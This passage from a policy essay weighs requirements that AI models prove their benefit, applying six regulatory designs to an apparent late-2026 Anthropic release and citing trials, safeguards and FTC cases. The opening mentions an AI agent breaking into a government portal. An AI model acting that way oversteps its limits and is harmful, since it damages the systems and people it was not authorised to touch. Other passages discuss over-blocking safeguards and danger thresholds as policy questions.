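A benefit requirement would do little about most of these harms, such as break-ins, which safety tests are meant to prevent. An agent that breaks into a government portal may be very good at the task its user gave it, so it could pass a trial that measured only task performance.

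### The argument from popularity

More than a billion people use AI. According to Fortune, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It may seem absurd to demand trials of something that so many people choose to use and many pay for.

But many products have sold well without working, such as the ginkgo and vitamin E supplements that failed in large trials. Tobacco, too, has more than a billion users, many of whom would like to stop.

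People don't always choose AI freely, either. He and colleagues note that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Companies also buy AI in the hope of future gains, so their spending shows what they expect from it more than what it has done for them. That hope would explain why so many of the French firms were using AI before they had seen any gains.

The best reply is that AI users can often see the result for themselves. A programmer can run the code, and a tourist soon finds out whether the waiter understood the translation. They can easily repeat the test every day. Many can also compare products, since respondents to the consumer surplus survey used an average of 2.6 AI tools each. Someone taking vitamin E can't do any of this. For tasks like these, continued use is good evidence of a benefit, and more up to date than any trial.

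But a user can see that a result is good without seeing whether AI helped. The tourist knows that he couldn't have spoken Korean without it. The programmers in METR's first trial could see that their code worked, but not how long it would have taken them to write it without AI, so they didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. METR (2026) thinks programmers probably work faster with the newer tools. It also says it can't reliably measure the time per task of programmers who run several agents at once, and those programmers may find it just as hard to judge for themselves.

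In education and health, the result that matters may come months later or never be visible. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could see it helping with their practice problems, so they had little reason to stop using it before the exam.

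## Forms a benefit requirement could take

A benefit requirement could cover a whole model or one of its uses, and it could take effect before or after release. The proof could go to a regulator or a customer. Six designs cover most of this range. Applying each to the same release shows how much they differ.

### The release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with "beneficial applications" in those fields can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Fable's safeguards flag a question, a weaker model usually answers it, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

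Applicants for access to Mythos must prove several things, but not that the model will help them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access. Security teams and independent researchers who want Mythos for defense must verify their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Professional "red teams," who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, must also show evidence of their skills or accreditation, and they wait two weeks or, at present, longer. The highest level, for testing systems such as power grids, has no target time because Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

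In *Trusted Access for Life Sciences*, OpenAI similarly asks biologists for a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. These checks help establish that an applicant is trustworthy, but an applicant could pass them all and still find that the model didn't help with its work.

Fable 5.2 also had a close substitute in Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, which the company recommends for most everyday coding and office work. Fable 5.2 is much better at long projects, acceptably completing 41.3 percent of those in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5. By the earlier calculation, with an hour of checking, an 11.5-hour project takes an average of 7.8 hours with Fable 5.2 and 10.1 with Opus 5.5. People who had to wait for Fable 5.2 might therefore have lost about two hours on such a project, and little on everyday work.

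### Proof of net benefit for every model

The broadest design would require a developer to convince a national regulator before release that its model would do more good than harm across all its uses. The developer would need trials of common uses, tests for dangerous abilities and some estimate of the effects on people who never use the model.

Before release, Anthropic's model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. These are real benefits, but nobody knows how to add them to the hours that office workers save, or how to subtract the harm from a cyberattack.

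A serious application would probably need something like the trials of 20 uses described earlier, with 64,000 participants. If Anthropic had taken two months to recruit them, three to run short trials and one to analyze the results, and the regulator had taken three more to decide, the release would have come in August 2027. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so at that pace it would have had three or four newer versions by then.

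A benefit requirement that covered only release would have made everyone outside Anthropic wait for Mythos, including the security teams that now use it. Anthropic's own engineers could still have used the model, as they did before release, for software migrations that the company says were otherwise infeasible. Such a rule would therefore let AI companies keep the best models to themselves for months. A rule that also covered internal use would be hard to enforce, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use as one of the main challenges for any approval scheme.

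The most serious objection to a benefit requirement is that officials would have to judge what is good for society. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a policy statement on AI systems that suppress accuracy. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth."

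Judging net benefit would give officials far more discretion than judging accuracy. They would have to decide whether faster programming is worth fewer jobs for young programmers, and whether helping people write political speeches counts as a benefit. An administration could delay releases by a company it disliked, and nobody could prove its stated reasons wrong.

Governments make similar judgments about nuclear reactors and genetically modified carnations, but each of those products has one main purpose. Even with published criteria and independent panels to limit the abuse, officials would have no common scale for comparing black holes with job losses. The objection is very strong here, but weaker when the developer names the benefit and the regulator only checks whether it is real.

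### Proof for each use

A narrower rule would exempt general use and require proof of benefit only when a company sells AI for a particular use. It could cover every advertised use or only a list of high-stakes uses, such as diagnosis, tutoring, hiring and lending. Before the first sale, the seller of the finished product would submit results from a controlled trial to the regulator for that field.

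A rule that covered every advertised use would be easy to avoid. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 promotes six uses, including coding, scientific research and financial analysis. Anthropic could have run six trials, or it could have deleted those headings and sold the same model on November 9. If the rule covered only high-stakes uses, the public release would also have gone ahead on time, but a bank that wanted the model to decide on loans would have had to wait for a product with proven benefit.

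Security software could also be on the list. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. It has run on Mythos 5 since August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Before moving it to Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could scan the same 200 programs with both models and ask experts to check the findings without knowing which model made each one. The comparison might take six weeks.

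But finding more flaws may not make anyone safer if engineers already have more patches than they can install. A better endpoint would be the number of serious flaws fixed within 60 days. Measuring that would require separate groups of companies and take perhaps four months in all, during which customers would continue to use Mythos 5.

This rule would entrench large firms the most, because many of the products it covers come from startups, which may not be able to afford a trial. A government could pay for trials, or let several companies rely on one trial of a teaching method they all use. It could also let a small company sell to a limited number of customers during its trial. That seems better than exempting small companies altogether, which would leave their customers with unproven products indefinitely.

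People could also get around the rule by using a general chatbot or a foreign model. The rule would work best when an institution chooses the product, since a school district or a bank can't easily hide what it buys. It would do little for someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home, and that person may need the protection more.

### Proof in proportion to danger

A regulator could instead require proof of benefit only if tests found a serious danger. The developer would then have to show an auditor or the regulator that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk, and greater risks would require stronger evidence. The FRONTIER Act contains a weak version of this requirement, since it lets auditors count benefits that a developer merely anticipates.

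Anthropic's biology tests suggest how a benefit test might work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes them from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In one exercise, people had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with help from Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological danger, and Mowshowitz agrees.

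The 15-day estimate is evidence of benefit as well as danger, because a model that saves an honest biologist three weeks might also save a malicious one some time. But it is weak evidence of either, because it depends on people's estimates of what would have happened without the model. The programmers in METR's first trial got the same kind of estimate wrong.

The regulator would have to set the danger threshold in advance, because a developer that chooses the threshold and interprets the results can decide for itself whether it has to prove any benefit. Mowshowitz complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed the biology threshold, and calls such assessments "a function of vibes." He also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

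Safeguards would reduce the benefit a developer has to prove. Suppose a model without them had a one in 100 chance of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and safeguards cut that chance to one in 10,000. The expected loss would fall from $100 million to $1 million, so the developer would have to show only a hundredth as much benefit. Fable 5.2 might then have gone on sale immediately, while Mythos 5.2 might have needed evidence from its users first.

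But safeguards can also block useful work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, Anthropic reduced false alarms by having Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology questions, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A regulator that considered only danger would have had no reason to object to the stricter safeguards.

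Requiring proof of benefit for Mythos could also delay the work of people who defend computer systems. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. The company says this gave them time to fix flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available or reached attackers. A three-month trial before anyone had access would have used up much of that time.

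The best option is to make the first defenders part of the trial. Approved organizations would get the model immediately, and the regulator would use their results to decide, perhaps three months later, whether to allow wider access. Products that give customers only a patch or an alert could be released first, since their users can't ask the model to write an attack. A rule like this would require Anthropic to find out how many flaws the defenders fixed, a figure missing from its account of the April program.

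### Release that lapses without proof

A lapse rule would let a developer release its model for a limited time or to a limited group. The permission would end unless the developer provided evidence of benefit from actual use.

Anthropic already releases some models in stages to manage danger. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company limited one such model to a handful of organizations, then released a public version less than three months later. The public version had new safeguards, but Anthropic did not have to show that the early users had benefited before releasing it.

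With a one-year limit, both versions of the November model would have been released on time, and Anthropic would have had until November 2027 to show a benefit in specified uses. The queue for Mythos would allow an inexpensive randomized trial. High demand has already slowed the reviews for red teams. If 400 qualified organizations applied and Anthropic could admit only 200 in the first two months, it could choose the 200 by lottery and then compare how many serious flaws each group fixed. If the standard deviation between organizations is as large as the average number of fixes, a trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 28 percent. The lottery wouldn't lengthen the average wait, and Anthropic could admit operators with an urgent need without it.

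By November 2027, hardly anyone would still be using Mythos 5.2. The permission would therefore have to cover a use, such as scanning code for flaws, and carry over to later models. Otherwise a developer could avoid the deadline by releasing a new version every few months. If the permission did carry over, the regulator would have to decide how much a trial of Mythos 5.2 shows about later models.

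The risk is that the follow-up comes late or never, as with many of the FDA's accelerated approvals. Germany has a stricter rule for health apps. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps from an official list, and health insurers pay for them. An app with incomplete evidence can be listed provisionally for a year, with a possible extension, but it comes off the list if its maker doesn't show a benefit. Several apps have come off. The maker of a provisional app therefore risks losing its income, whereas a drug company with an overdue trial gains from the delay.

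Automatic expiry is less realistic for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, who would protest if it disappeared. A regulator could follow the German example by withdrawing only the right to sell the model for the unproven use. Even that requires control over the product, so permission to release a downloadable model would in practice be permanent.

### Evidence for advertising claims

American law already requires advertisers to have evidence that provides a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they make it. Nobody approves the advertisement in advance, and the FTC usually sees the evidence only if it investigates. Under FTC policy, the amount of evidence required depends on factors including the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true and the cost of producing the evidence. A company that advertises medical advice should therefore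 need much better evidence than one that advertises help with birthday poems.

The clearest example in AI is Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised the software as 98 percent accurate, when independent testing on general text had found 53 percent, close to chance. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence." Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) also finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening."

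The FTC has brought cases like these against very few of the companies that sell AI. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases between 2024 and May 2026. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) reports more than a dozen in 2025 alone, presumably because she uses a broader definition.

But the rule is fairly broad. According to DLA Piper, seven of the last eight cases concerned claims to other businesses. Fleischaker adds that the FTC has also charged vendors that supplied misleading marketing material for others to use. The advertising industry's own review body objects to productivity claims based on users' perceptions instead of measurements, and METR's first trial supports that objection.

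This rule would not have delayed the release of Fable 5.2, but Anthropic would have needed evidence for its claims that day. Anthropic says that the model "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences," and it published test scores ahead of the listed rivals in both. Its claim that the model can build financial reports "that could take a week of effort" would need different evidence, such as how long analysts take to write similar reports. Anthropic would not have had to prove that customers would earn more or make better decisions, because it promised neither.

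The rule's main weakness is that a company can avoid promising anything testable, for example by calling its chatbot "a new way to think." The FTC is also reluctant to go beyond policing false claims. According to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, reasoning that "consumers benefit from the invention and availability of new tools." Standards for good evidence of AI performance were also still developing in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

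Congress could require companies that sell AI for high-stakes uses to state whether a controlled trial has shown a benefit. This would not delay releases, and companies could no longer avoid the question by saying nothing. But courts might reject the requirement as compelled speech, and buyers might ignore the statements, as many people ignore the disclaimers on dietary supplements.

### Proof demanded by buyers

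Hospitals, school districts and government agencies could refuse to buy an AI product until the seller showed that it helped their own patients, pupils or staff. Each buyer, or a body acting for many buyers, would judge the evidence, and anyone else could still use the product.

Some health systems require evidence of a drug's benefit before they will pay for it, even after regulators have approved it. In August 2024, Britain's drug regulator approved lecanemab, which slows Alzheimer's disease slightly. The same day, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service in England on what to pay for, said in draft guidance that the benefit was too small to justify the cost. Medicare sometimes covers a treatment only for patients who take part in a study of it. For AI, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office required federal agencies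 to document the expected benefit of high-impact systems before using them. Agencies could use qualitative analysis instead of measurements, so they could comply without running a trial.

A hospital group considering Mythos 5.2 for its security team could compare it with Opus 5.5 for eight weeks. Suppose Mythos scans 200 of the group's programs, and for each program it reads 5 million tokens (small chunks of text) and writes half a million. At Anthropic's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the scans would cost $12,000. Paying staff to check the findings would probably cost more. Only this hospital group would have to wait for Mythos, and it would have Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The public would have Fable 5.2 from the first day.

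Buyers' demands can entrench large firms too. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and if each asked for its own trial, only the biggest companies could respond to them all. Most districts also lack the staff to run a trial or judge one. For example, 50 districts could take part in one trial and a state could publish the results for the rest, so a startup would need to prove its product only once.

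It is harder to make buyers care about effects on other people, such as the good applicants that hiring software rejects. Public bodies are more likely to care because they answer to patients, parents and voters. They could require sellers to measure these effects. Private buyers probably won't require this unless a law makes them.

### How the designs compare

Every entry in this table is a judgment based on the examples above. The delays are for the November release, and the costs are for producing the evidence.

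| Design | Delay | Cost | Coverage of third-party harm | Feasibility today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit for every model | About nine months for everyone outside Anthropic | Very high | Broadest in principle, but nobody knows how to measure it | Very low |
| Proof for each use | None for general use; from six weeks to a school year for high-stakes products | Manageable for large firms, high for startups | Good if trials follow outsiders | Moderate; the FDA already reviews some medical AI this way |
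| Proof in proportion to danger | None for Fable or the first defenders; about three months for wider access to Mythos | Moderate | Good for disasters, poor for everyday harm | Moderate; the danger thresholds are still vague |
| Release that lapses without proof | None at first | Moderate | Fair, but only after some harm has occurred | Moderate for hosted models, very low for downloadable ones |
| Evidence for advertising claims | None | Low | Poor | High; already law |
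| Proof demanded by buyers | Weeks or months, only for the buyers that ask | Low if buyers share trials | Poor for private buyers, better for public ones | High for large buyers, low for small ones acting alone |
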